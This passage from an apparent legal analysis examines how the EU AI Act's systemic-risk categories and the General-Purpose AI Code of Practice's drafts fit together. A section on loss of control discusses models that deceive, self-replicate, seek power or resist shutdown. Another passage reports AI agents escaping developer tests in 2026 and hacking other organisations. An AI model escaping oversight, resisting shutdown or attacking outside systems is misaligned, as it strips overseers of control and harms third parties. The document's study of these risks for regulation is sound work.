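The environmental effects also meet the four criteria. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and a hotter planet increases the demand for cooling, which uses more energy.

The second step is the weakest because emissions come from the electricity a model uses, not from what it can do. The same model emits less if it runs on wind power. Hacker and colleagues could reply that greater capability has so far required more computation. That is a fair description of the industry, but the argument requires a loose reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

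Another problem is that a single model's effect is small. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly the EU average, it emits 48,000 tonnes. The EU emits around three billion tonnes a year, so the run adds less than 0.002%. Using the model afterwards may add much more, but a provider could still argue that its own model has no significant impact, and so could every other provider. Smuha calls this the problem of "many hands", in which many organisations together cause the harm, so no single one seems responsible. Article 55 makes the problem worse by having each provider assess its own models. The Act also requires providers to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy consumption, which would at least allow the Commission to add up the figures.

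Deliberate damage fits the definition better. If an advanced model helped someone engineer a fungus that wiped out a wild plant species, the harm would depend directly on the model's capabilities, and the fungus might never infect a human.

Animal welfare is the oddest candidate for this heading. A model might detect disease in poultry so early that a company could keep twice as many birds in each shed. The meat would be safe and cheap and the workers unharmed, but the birds would suffer, and their suffering comes under none of the first four headings. EU law does recognise it, since Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires governments to pay full regard to animals' welfare in areas that include the internal market and technological development.

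Calling this a harm to "society" means either counting the birds as members of society or saying that people share a value in treating them decently. The second reading fits the wording better, but then the severity of the harm would, strangely, depend on how much people care about the birds rather than how much the birds suffer.

Uuk and colleagues' category of harms to non-humans also includes the development of AI capable of suffering. The Code's phrase "non-human welfare" is broad enough to cover this. There is no accepted test for whether an AI system can suffer, so a provider couldn't estimate the probability or severity of the harm. For now, it could do little more than record the uncertainty and follow the research.

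### Unreliable information at scale

Many false answers cause harm that falls under another heading. Wrong advice about a drug can endanger health, and an invented accusation can violate a person's rights. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to child murder. They consider such a case serious but not systemic, as long as it remains exceptional.

In their view, hallucinations become systemic when plausible falsehoods are so common that people stop trusting their sources, including the evidence used in courts. They cite a study that found error rates of 17% and 33% in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, though those products have since changed. A client may lose a case because a lawyer relied on an invented judgment. The harm becomes systemic when many lawyers do this, because judges then have to check every citation, trials take longer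 for everyone, and people have less reason to trust the outcome.

Kommerskollegium distinguishes two ways a society's information can deteriorate. In one, groups rely on incompatible sources and can no longer agree on what counts as evidence. In the other, most people come to share the same false belief. AI models could reduce the first problem and worsen the second. If a thousand journalists check a fact in a thousand independent sources, each wrong 2% of the time, about 20 journalists get it wrong and the rest can correct them. If they all ask one model with the same error rate that gives everyone the same answer, they are all wrong on 2% of questions. Kommerskollegium acknowledges that researchers still dispute how large such effects are in practice.

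Hallucinations and environmental harm both meet Hacker and colleagues' own four criteria, but only environmental harm clearly qualifies under the Act as they read it. The difference comes from the Act's "specific to" condition, because energy use rises with capability while error rates tend to fall. The Act could therefore cover a model's energy use more easily than its false answers. Keeping "society as a whole" open-ended can't fix this, because it only widens the kinds of harm that count.

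### Arguments for an open item

Legislators can't list every harm in advance, as the history of the AI Act suggests. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the negotiators then had to add rules for a kind of model that the proposal had not anticipated. Amending the Act for a new harm would take years each time.

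Article 3(65) covers only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a truly unforeseeable harm falls outside it however open the list is. The open item, "society as a whole", still matters because a provider has to keep assessing its model after release, and a harm that nobody foresaw in 2024 may be foreseeable to a company with two years of data on how people use its product.

A further argument is that societal harm often has no victim who could complain. Smuha gives three reasons:

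- People may not know that an AI system affected them, or may be unable to prove it.
- The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit.
- People may agree to a practice because it benefits them, even though it harms others. For example, someone who shares personal data in return for a free service may help a political campaign to target other people.

Environmental law faced a similar problem. According to Smuha, the EU responded with impact assessments open to public comment, an independent agency to monitor the environment, and rights to information and legal review that people can use without having been personally harmed. The systemic-risk rules adopt part of this approach. A provider must look for harm whether or not anyone complains, and the Commission can enforce that duty without a claimant. Limiting the rules to harms with identifiable victims would remove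 much of that advantage.

Opponents might answer that a public authority can protect voters or the environment just as well under headings that name them. That is a good argument for adding such headings, but the Act has only one heading for all of these harms.

### Arguments against an open item

Carey mainly objects that an open category undermines legal certainty, because a company can't tell from the law what it has to do. Carey argues that the concept of systemic risk leaves this to be settled later, largely by the providers, and that threats to democracy are especially diffuse and hard to quantify. *AI Act and DSA*, on the website AI-Regulation.com, adds that providers unsure of the rules may pay for exhaustive assessments to protect themselves legally, without preventing much harm.

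Defenders of the category can point out that the other conditions in Article 3(65) exclude many risks, and that the Code gives examples of those that remain. The Code's rule for doubtful cases is less helpful. Signatories are to interpret the list of risks using the definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk", but the definition of "systemic risk" itself contains the unclear phrase "society as a whole". Carey doesn't want to leave general-purpose AI unregulated, and the obvious way to address this objection is to publish guidance with worked examples.

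Andrea Palumbo, another legal scholar at KU Leuven, makes the more fundamental objection that deciding what the interest of "society as a whole" requires is a task for elected legislators. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (2025) calls this interest politically contentious and legally undefined, and bases the argument on two lines of cases. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not a wide discretion to make policy. Under Article 290 of the Treaty, the legislature also can't leave the essential elements of a law to the Commission. Palumbo's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025) uses coast guards as an example, since the legislature has to decide what powers they have to restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea.

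A provider makes decisions only about its own product, but these can restrict other people, as a coast guard's decisions can. If a company makes its model refuse all questions about candidates in the month before an election, it may reduce manipulation but also deprives millions of people of information. Palumbo expects providers to make some major decisions about fundamental rights in this way. The Commission's supervision doesn't bring these decisions back to the legislature, because the Commission isn't the legislature either.

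Palumbo is right that these choices are political, but the argument is too broad to count only against "society as a whole". Palumbo also lists public health and public security among the contested values, so deleting the last category would leave most of the problem in place. A court that accepted the argument would have to question the whole method of making companies assess systemic risks.

The remaining objection is that there is no agreed way to measure harm to society. Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whatever method gives the lowest score. They write mainly about AI systems, but the danger is at least as great for models. For example, a provider could measure damage to democracy by counting users' complaints about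 election answers, find very few, and conclude that the risk is low.

Smuha proposes breaking an abstract interest into parts. The World Justice Project, for example, publishes an index that compares the rule of law in different countries. The Code also allows providers to describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". But a national index can't show what caused a change. If a country's score for fair courts falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the reason might be a new government, a budget cut or an AI model. Providers would do better to measure earlier steps in the chain, such as how much talking to the model changes people's opinions compared with talking to an older one, and how many voters use the model for political questions. These measurements wouldn't show how severe the harm is, but they would be harder to manipulate than a score the company invented itself.

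### Reading the last item in the light of the other four

Lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list by looking at the specific terms before it. If a sign bans "bicycles, scooters, skateboards and other vehicles" from a path, few people would think it bans wheelchairs. This approach would limit "society as a whole" to harms that resemble those to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. A company could argue for this narrow reading on grounds of legal certainty.

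The wording gives this argument limited support. Article 3(65) ends by naming a different holder of interests, society, rather than with "or other interests". The word "public" also names a holder of interests in two of the earlier items. The first four items have little in common, since they include a patient's health, a warehouse owner's property and the survival of the state. If damage to democracy had to resemble a rights violation or a security threat, the last item would add almost nothing. Recital 110 also mentions democratic processes separately from public security, which suggests that the drafters saw a difference.

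At the other extreme, the phrase could cover any change that a provider or an official thinks bad for society. Uuk and colleagues' category of irreversible change includes lasting negative changes to cultural norms and human relationships. For example, millions of people may come to prefer AI companions to friends and partners. People would disagree about whether that is a serious loss or a private choice, and it is hard to see why a technology company or the AI Office should decide.

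A middle course would use the first four items to judge how serious a harm must be, and the rest of EU law to identify which shared interests count. Article 1 of the Act names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The Treaties protect animal welfare, and recital 110 adds economic security. Under this approach, damage to elections clearly qualifies if it is serious enough. Concentrated power qualifies when it weakens democracy or the rule of law, and unreliable information qualifies when it does similar damage, for instance to the courts. A general decline in friendship does not qualify, although an increase in depression caused by loneliness could count as harm to public health.

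This reading would also answer part of Palumbo's objection, because legislators would already have chosen the interests, and providers would decide only how far a model threatens them. But it would miss any kind of harm that no EU law yet recognises. Supporters of a fully open item would say, with some justification, that society needs one for exactly these harms. Still, it would be unreasonable to fine a company for failing to protect an interest that no legislator has named. A provider that notices such a harm could still report it to the AI Office, and legislators could then decide whether the law should cover it.

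## Risks that fit several categories or none

The Code leaves signatories to work out which of the four specified risks threatens which of the five interests. Most of the risks threaten several interests, but loss of control threatens none until something else happens.

### The four risks set against the five interests

The grid below is an original attempt to supply the missing connections. Neither the Act nor the Code contains such a grid, and a careful reader could dispute several of the marks, which have these meanings:

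- Direct: the event in the Code's entry would normally harm the interest without anything further happening.
- Indirect: the harm depends on a further step, such as what an attacker or a government does next.
- Absent: any harm to the interest would come through another interest in the same row.

Because every death could also count as a harm to the right to life, the column for fundamental rights leaves out death and injury.

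| Risk | Public health | Safety | Public security | Fundamental rights | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Direct: pathogens, poisons and radiation make people ill | Direct: an accident or attack injures the people exposed | Direct: an attack threatens the population | Indirect: a government may respond with quarantines or surveillance | Indirect: contaminated land or lost trust may follow |
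| Loss of control | Indirect: the model would have to disrupt hospitals or help to make a pathogen | Indirect: the model would have to be running equipment that can hurt someone | Indirect: the model would have to attack essential services | Indirect: the model would have to spy on people or treat them unfairly | Indirect: the model would have to interfere with elections or other shared institutions |
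| Cyber offence | Indirect: hospitals have to lose power or records | Indirect: equipment has to fail while people depend on it | Direct: large attacks disrupt essential services | Direct: intruders gain access to private data | Indirect: people may stop trusting online banking or official records |
| Harmful manipulation | Indirect: people have to act on false health claims | Absent: injuries would come through bad health decisions or public disorder | Indirect: officials have to weaken defences, or crowds turn violent | Direct: covert influence interferes with freedom of thought | Direct: it distorts elections and public debate |

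The link between CBRN risks and public health is the least controversial. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. The experts warned that AI is getting better at tasks such as designing pathogens, which reduces the expertise needed for biological misuse and could create major public health risks.

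The table's "indirect" rating for the link between cyber offence and safety is more doubtful. The link is rated this way because most attacks on computers break nothing physical. But if attackers make a power station's turbine spin until it breaks apart, they damage property directly, and product law treats property damage as a safety matter. The rating for an attack like that should be "direct".

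### Coverage, exclusivity and orphans

The grid makes it possible to test the Code's list in three ways:

- Coverage: does every interest have at least one specified risk that threatens it directly?
- Exclusivity: does each risk have one home, meaning a single interest that it threatens directly?
- Orphans: is there a risk that threatens no interest directly?

The list covers every category of harm, but three of them have only one direct risk each. CBRN is the only listed risk that directly threatens public health or safety, and harmful manipulation is the only one that directly threatens society as a whole. Microsoft asked the drafters to drop manipulation from the compulsory list, which would have left that last category without a direct risk.

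The coverage test is also easy to pass, because an interest needs only one direct mark, however little of the interest that mark covers. Safety counts as covered because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear accidents injure people, but this leaves out warehouse workers injured by a badly directed crane. Fundamental rights count as covered because of manipulation and stolen data, although neither has much to do with a model that rejects job applicants by surname. A provider that read the four risks as a summary of the five interests would miss both cases.

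None of the risks fits exactly one legal category. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks fit three categories, cyber offence and manipulation fit two each, and loss of control fits none.

The Act doesn't require each risk to fit into exactly one category. A provider has to assess a pathogen risk whether the harm falls under one heading or three, and a risk listed under several headings is at least hard to overlook. Overlap causes errors when someone adds the category totals together, because the same risk is counted more than once.

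### Adding up the columns

A company ranking its risks might estimate that a pathogen made with its model's help would kill 1,000 people and that a cyber-attack on the electricity supply would kill 2,000. If it enters the deaths under every category where the grid has a direct mark and adds up each row, the pathogen scores 3,000, because the same 1,000 deaths appear under public health, safety and public security, while the cyber-attack scores 2,000, because its deaths appear only under public security. The company would then rank the pathogen as worse, although it would kill half as many people.

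Incidents that fit several categories also affect how published statistics should be read. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses records from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to show that AI incidents harm rights, physical safety and economic assets. The paper calculates each type's share of all the harm labels in the records, so an incident with three labels has three times the weight of an incident with one. This is a reasonable way to describe the labels, but it doesn't show what proportion of incidents harmed somebody's rights.

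To avoid double counting, one can count each harm once and then note every interest it affects. Suppose an outbreak makes 10,000 people ill, and the closure of overcrowded hospitals leaves 2,000 other patients without treatment. All 12,000 fall under public health, and the 2,000 also fall under public security because they were harmed by the failure of an essential service. Adding the two categories would give 14,000, but only 12,000 people were harmed. It would also be a mistake to consider only the largest category, because hospital closures do damage that the number of patients doesn't capture, such as the loss of public order.

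A single incident can also involve more than one risk. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 also hacked other organisations, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen attributed the incidents to a loss of control, according to Punto Informatico. If a company put the chance of an agent escaping at 2%, the chance of a major cyber-attack at 3% and the chance of both at 1%, the chance of at least one would be 4%, not the 5% it would get by adding the first two figures.

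The opposite mistake, leaving a risk untested because it fits two categories, is probably more dangerous. If one team is responsible for cyber offence and another for loss of control, each may assume that the other has tested whether an agent could escape by hacking.

### Loss of control

The final Code's entry on loss of control describes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It then lists what might cause this, including misalignment (a model's goals or behaviour conflicting with what people intend), deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Nearly all of these causes also appear among the Code's sources of risk. The entry therefore covers the causes and the loss of control in some detail, but not the harm to people that could follow.

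An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from December 2024, went further. It called the risk "loss of human oversight" and covered an inability to control powerful autonomous AI that might "as a result pose threats to public safety" or lead to other systemic risks. Under that wording, a provider could connect loss of oversight to a harm either by showing a threat to public safety or by tracing it to a risk that had its own category, such as a cyber-attack.

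The two versions would treat some cases differently. Suppose engineers find that a model in a sealed laboratory does not shut down when commanded, but it has no internet connection and only writes poems. Under the second draft, someone could argue that this was not yet a systemic risk because nothing threatened the public. The case already fits the final wording because people can no longer reliably shut the model down.

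This makes the final wording harder to evade, because a provider can't leave out loss of control just because it hasn't thought of how that could hurt anyone. This matters more for loss of control than for other risks, since a model that works against its overseers might do so in a way they hadn't thought of.

But the provider still has to estimate severity, and the entry offers no starting point for that. The provider has to invent scenarios, and its answer will depend heavily on the rarest ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing control of a model. If that happens, there is a 90% chance that engineers regain control before anyone is hurt, a 9% chance that 100 people die and a 1% chance that 100,000 die. The expected number of deaths is:

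0.01 × (0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000) = about 10

About 99% of that figure comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000. Nobody can measure such a probability by testing, so two competent providers could easily reach figures that differ by a factor of 100.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI and was written by more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes human control for an afternoon would fit the Code's definition but not this one. Even with the narrower definition, the report found that experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes, up to human extinction, are plausible.

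Their account is more useful for identifying which interests are at stake. They list three conditions for loss of control: a model has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The third depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and on the model's access and permissions. These features also largely determine what the model could harm first. The obvious concern is public security for a model that runs a power grid, and fundamental rights for one that can read millions of private messages. A provider could therefore use a model's access and permissions to list the interests at stake, and add others if the model could gain more access by itself.

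### Is losing control a harm in itself?

The grid assigns loss of control to no category, but there is a good argument that it belongs under harm to society as a whole. The public has an interest in being able to direct whatever holds great power over it. If an army stopped taking orders from the government, most people would say that the country had already suffered serious harm, even if the soldiers stayed in their barracks. On this view, losing control of a sufficiently powerful model directly harms society, whatever the model does next.

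The second draft's list of additional risks included large-scale negative effects on "human agency", among other interests. That phrase would have given loss of control an obvious category, but the final Code's examples don't include it. A provider could still use democracy or concentration of power, since both concern who gets to decide, but neither fits well when no person has gained the power that others lost.

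The objection holds for powerful systems but not for the model that writes poems. An escaped agent that rents a server and achieves nothing hasn't taken away anyone's ability to govern themselves. The Code's term "near miss", defined as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, fits such cases better. So the mark under society as a whole should perhaps change from indirect to direct as the model's power grows, though the Code doesn't specify at what point.

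People can also lose control of an AI system that never escapes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so much that they no longer direct important decisions. Suppose a country's tax office, courts and hospitals all depend on one model. Officials can still switch it off, but the country would stop functioning if they did. It is unclear whether they have lost "the ability to … shut down a model" in the Code's sense. Read literally, they haven't, because the switch works. It may be better not to count an option nobody could reasonably use as an ability, but that reading would put a lot of ordinary dependence on technology in the same category as a rogue agent.

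Railway engineers treat brake failure as a hazard in its own right, even though a train with no brakes may roll harmlessly to a stop, because failed brakes can lead to many different accidents and good brakes prevent all of them. The same argument supports listing loss of control as a risk, although it is a mechanism with no specific harm attached. Keeping a reliable way to stop a model protects every interest in the grid, and a provider that had to divide the problem into five would probably do the same work five times or not at all. However, loss of control can't be compared with the other specified risks until someone has traced it to a harm.

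### Automated AI research

A model's ability to do AI research is even further from any harm. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, still listed it as one of six risks, alongside loss of control. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the reason was that it could greatly speed up AI development and so lead to unpredictable results. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper also lists AI research and loss of control as separate risks.

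In the second draft, automated research appeared both as an example within loss of human oversight and on the list of capabilities that might cause systemic risks. The drafters added that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". In the final Code, the ability to automate AI research is a source of risk.

By the grid's criteria, automated research belongs there. Faster research harms nobody directly, and some of it will produce better medicines or safer models. It leads to injury only if it produces a more capable model, that model has a dangerous ability, and somebody misuses the model or loses control of it. If automated research had its own row, all five marks would be indirect, and each harm would come through one of the other risks. Loss of control at least has scenarios of its own, such as a model that resists being shut down.

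The argument for keeping automated AI research as a named risk is that it can make all the others worse at once. Suppose a government needs 18 months to protect its power grid against a new hacking ability. If a new generation of models arrives every 12 months, the defences will be one or two generations out of date by the time they are ready. If automated research shortens that interval to three months, they will be six generations out of date. Each model might be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, so a provider that assesses each model separately could find every one acceptable.

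The change of list means that a signatory must consider automated research as a capability when it looks for systemic risks, but doesn't have to set a risk tier for it or decide whether the research itself is acceptable. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must still estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and faster research should bring those dates forward. The Code also counts a company's own use of a model as use, so a company can't ignore the issue just because only its staff have access.

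Some automated research also still falls under a specified risk, because the entry on loss of control mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The boundary is odd, because the entry covers a model that builds its successor without supervision but doesn't obviously cover one that makes human researchers ten times faster while they approve every step. The next generation might arrive just as soon in either case.

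### Thirteen categories from the academic literature

The difficulties could be specific to the Code's short list. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* provides a longer list to check this against. Uuk and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,781 documents. They removed duplicates, and three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452 by title and abstract. That left 112 to read more closely, of which they analysed 86. They identified 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

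Most of the categories have a best place among the five interests, although some belong partly under others as well:

| Best fit | Categories |
|---|---|
| Public health | None |
| Safety | None |
| Public security | Security; warfare |
| Fundamental rights | Discrimination; fundamental rights |
| Society as a whole | Democracy; economy; environment; harms to non-humans; information; power |
| No good fit | Control; governance; irreversible change |

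The three categories in the last row don't fit the legal categories, each for a different reason. "Control" covers AI acting against human interests but doesn't specify which interests, so it is the same uncategorized risk discussed earlier. "Governance" covers failures of regulation and oversight, which leave other dangers in place rather than injuring anyone directly. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, and any kind of harm can be irreversible, so the Code lists it among the characteristics of systemic risks, not among the types.

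The list of 50 sources of risk confirms that control and governance are hard to classify as risks. It includes AI goals that differ from human intentions, limited human oversight, and development that outpaces regulation. These sources closely resemble the descriptions of the control and governance categories. Uuk and colleagues tried to separate risks from their sources, as the Code's drafters did, and had the same difficulty.

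More surprisingly, neither public health nor safety is the best fit for any category. Harm to health is covered under biological weapons and pollution, but ordinary accidents hardly appear. The search terms probably explain this more than the level of danger does. The search paired AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm", which an engineer writing about a robot that crushes a worker's hand would have little reason to use. The distribution also can't show how serious the risks are, since it reflects only what academics have written about. Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid review, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed.

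Nearly half the categories fall under society as a whole, the vaguest of the five interests. A provider that treated that interest as a small leftover category would ignore much of what academics mean by systemic risk.

### A different four from the same recital

The Code's drafters took recital 110 into account when they chose the four specified risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) used the same recital but chose a different four: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN, and harmful bias and discrimination. They asked 76 experts how well 27 precautions would work against each risk.

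Only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk appears in the same form on both the survey's list and the Code's. The survey's category of critical sectors partly overlaps with the Code's category of cyber offence, since a power grid can fail because of an attack or a software fault. The survey's category of democratic processes overlaps with the Code's category of manipulation. Loss of control appears only on the Code's list, and discrimination only on the survey's.

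By the tests used above, the survey's list fits the legal categories more neatly than the Code's. It covers all five interests, and each of its four risks falls under at least one of them. Three fall mainly under a single interest: risks to critical sectors under public security, risks to democratic processes under society as a whole, and discrimination under fundamental rights. The fit is closer because the survey names harms, or something close to harms, while the Code names ways of causing them.

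A list of risks that closely matches the law leaves a provider with more technical work. An engineer can test whether a model finds and exploits flaws in software, but can't test directly for "disruption of critical sectors". The engineer would first have to break that down into causes, one of which would be cyber offence. A list that is easy to test avoids much of this work but leaves more of the legal work undone.

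The survey's results also suggest that some precautions work however a risk is classified. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range for independent audits before release was 62% to 87%. Agreement varied more for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, from 51% to 84%. If the experts are right, a company that misclassifies a risk will still get much of the benefit of incident reports and audits, but could rely on a filter where it does little good.

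These results are experts' opinions about precautions, not measurements of their effects. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people might have been more sceptical of that assumption.

### Sorting by how harm arises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the five interests altogether. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into three groups according to how the harm comes about:

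- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through fraud, manipulation, cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: AI fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. This group contains unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: harm results from widespread use across society and the economy. The examples are effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

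A scheme that sorts risks by mechanism has a place for loss of control, which is a mechanism and has no category in a scheme based on harms. The groups also correspond roughly to different precautions. For example, a company can check who its users are to prevent malicious use, but that won't repair a malfunction.

The Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use "systemic" differently, which can mislead readers. All four of the Code's specified risks are systemic in the legal sense. The report puts three of them under malicious use and the fourth under malfunctions, so none is systemic in its scheme. Mass unemployment is systemic in the report's scheme, but under the Act it would have to meet every condition in Article 3(65).

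A company that used these groups instead of the five interests would also miss some risks. The 2026 edition concentrates on dangers at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. This narrower scope suits its purpose but excludes much of what the Act protects under fundamental rights.

Sorting risks by mechanism also leaves overlaps, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Loss of control could begin with a malfunction or with someone deliberately instructing a model to escape. Manipulation can be a criminal's plan or the unintended result of training a chatbot to keep people talking.

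Sorting risks into malicious use, malfunction and widespread use also leaves some out. If a student using a model accidentally lets a pathogen escape, this isn't malicious use, and it isn't clearly a malfunction, because the model's advice was correct. A single laboratory accident doesn't come from widespread use either. The CBRN entry in the final Code covers this case because it refers to "attacks or accidents", whereas the second draft referred only to attacks.

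Another scheme, from Hacker and colleagues, sorts systemic risks by where they arise: in a single model, in several models that fail together, in a model built into a large online platform, or in a model built into an institution such as a court or a bank. Failures across several models are especially hard for the Act to handle. Suppose ten investment firms use models from ten providers, all trained on similar data, and each model sells 1% of the market's shares when prices fall by 5%. One firm's sales would make little difference, but all ten together would sell 10% of the market within minutes and could turn the fall into a crash.

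AI models from different providers could cause a financial crash by all selling at once. This risk falls under harm to society as a whole, because a crash threatens economic security. The Code also lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk. But each provider can test only the models it has access to, and each might correctly find that its own model does little damage alone. The AI Office receives reports on every signatory's models, so it is better placed to notice that they would all sell at once.

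## How the Code of Practice was drafted to match the Act

Many of these mismatches date from the drafting of the Code. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of interests such as public health, but the drafters had to name risks that engineers could test for. They tried four ways of connecting the two before finishing in July 2025.

The AI Office selected independent experts to draft the Code, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336.

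### Four versions in eight months

The table compares the first draft, which the European Commission released in November 2024, with the three versions that followed.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Further risks | Where the five interests appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may" identify others, such as major accidents and mass surveillance | All five, within a longer list of things that further risks might harm |
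| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to considering risks to infrastructure and reliability, risks to fundamental rights, and any other large-scale harm | All five, in a criterion for selecting risks; all except society as a whole again among the further risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Twelve examples "for potential consideration" | As three headings above the examples |
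| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Twelve examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks | As the five "types of risks" from which the search starts |

During drafting, the compulsory list shrank from six risks to four, and looking for other risks, which had been optional, became a required process.

The third draft interrupted that trend, though less sharply than its critics suggested. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory "shall" select any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee, provided the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But signatories had to consult the examples only "as appropriate", so a company that made little effort to look for risks would foresee few of them. The critics' word "optional" therefore fits the search for risks better than the duty to select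 those a company foresaw.

The Code's coverage of automated AI research narrowed with each draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the model-hosting platform's comments on the first draft, posted on 12 December, objected that automated research was at best a risk factor for other risks. The European Commission published the second draft a week later and no longer listed automated research as a separate risk. Both drafts mentioned the danger that AI development would speed up. The third draft, published in March, instead mentioned new models emerging without adequate precautions, and the final Code refers to a model "autonomously creating or improving" AI. Because the later texts dropped the concern about speed, the final entry doesn't clearly cover a model that makes human researchers ten times faster.

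Discrimination had a fuller entry in the second draft than in the first, but the new wording may have made it easier to remove. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", or what a model tends to do, whereas Article 3(65) of the Act refers to capabilities, or what a model can do. In March, the drafters narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the second draft had already tied discrimination to propensities instead. The second draft had also excluded intentional misuse, so it wouldn't have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to screen out one ethnic group.

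Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list throughout, but its meaning changed:

- In November, it included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge", which can happen without anyone manipulating people.
- In December, the drafters narrowed it to harmful manipulation on a large scale, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns.
- In March, they defined it by its effect on a person's decisions and added large-scale fraud. They also provided a strict test, under which the risk existed unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable manipulative techniques of the kind the Act prohibits.
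- In July, they dropped both the test and the mention of fraud, and added the distortion of beliefs.

Suppose a campaign convinces two million people that an honest election was rigged, but none of them acts on it. The July wording covers this, but the March wording probably would not, because nobody has taken a different decision. An AI agent that persuades thousands of pensioners to hand over their savings fitted the March wording exactly, whereas under the final Code a provider has to argue that the agent targets a large population.

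The link between manipulation and the five interests also changed between versions. The November, December and July versions mention fundamental or human rights and democracy, but the March version mentions neither. The December and March versions mention threats to safety in connection with loss of control, but the final text does not.

### The second draft's selection criteria

The second draft gives the fullest account of how the drafters chose the compulsory risks. Some of their criteria came from Article 3(65), although they left out the Union market and the spread of harm along the value chain. Other criteria concerned the nature of a risk, such as how quickly the harm arrives and whether anyone can reverse it. The drafters then added three practical criteria:

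- Coverage: major international frameworks recognise the risk. The draft's examples include the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, and work by the United Nations and the OECD.
- Assessability: methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and a model provider can use them in a meaningful way.
- Established practice: a provider, a scientist or someone else has already shown how to assess at least part of the risk.

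Cyber offence meets the practical criteria easily. A company can give its model a program with known flaws, count how many the model exploits, and repeat the test on the next model without knowing anything about its customers. Concentration of power is hard to assess because the danger depends on who controls the model and whether anyone can stop them, which testing the model can't show. Discrimination falls between the two. International frameworks recognise it and researchers have tests for it, but the result of a hiring test depends on the job and the other applicants.

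The practical criteria therefore favour attacks that a company can simulate in a laboratory over harm that builds up through ordinary use. They also favour risks that companies have already chosen to study. If nobody has to assess a risk, few people will develop tests for it, and the shortage of tests then becomes a reason not to require companies to assess the risk.

There is still a good case for criteria like these, because a company that has to assess something nobody knows how to assess will probably produce a long document of little use to the AI Office. The drafters also allowed for methods that someone could reasonably develop, so they didn't exclude a risk merely because it was new. The practical criteria didn't decide everything, since environmental harm never reached the compulsory list even though a provider can measure its energy use more easily than almost anything else.

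Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about the first draft. It argued that the list followed the safety policies of a few large developers, presumably because those companies would agree to it more readily. It thought the drafters had missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, which is companies using immature AI for important work. Its example was a bug in AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage, like the one that followed CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024. Hugging Face has an interest here, since many of its users are small developers for whom compulsory assessments are relatively expensive. But the example is good, and accidents of this kind are still not among the four specified risks.

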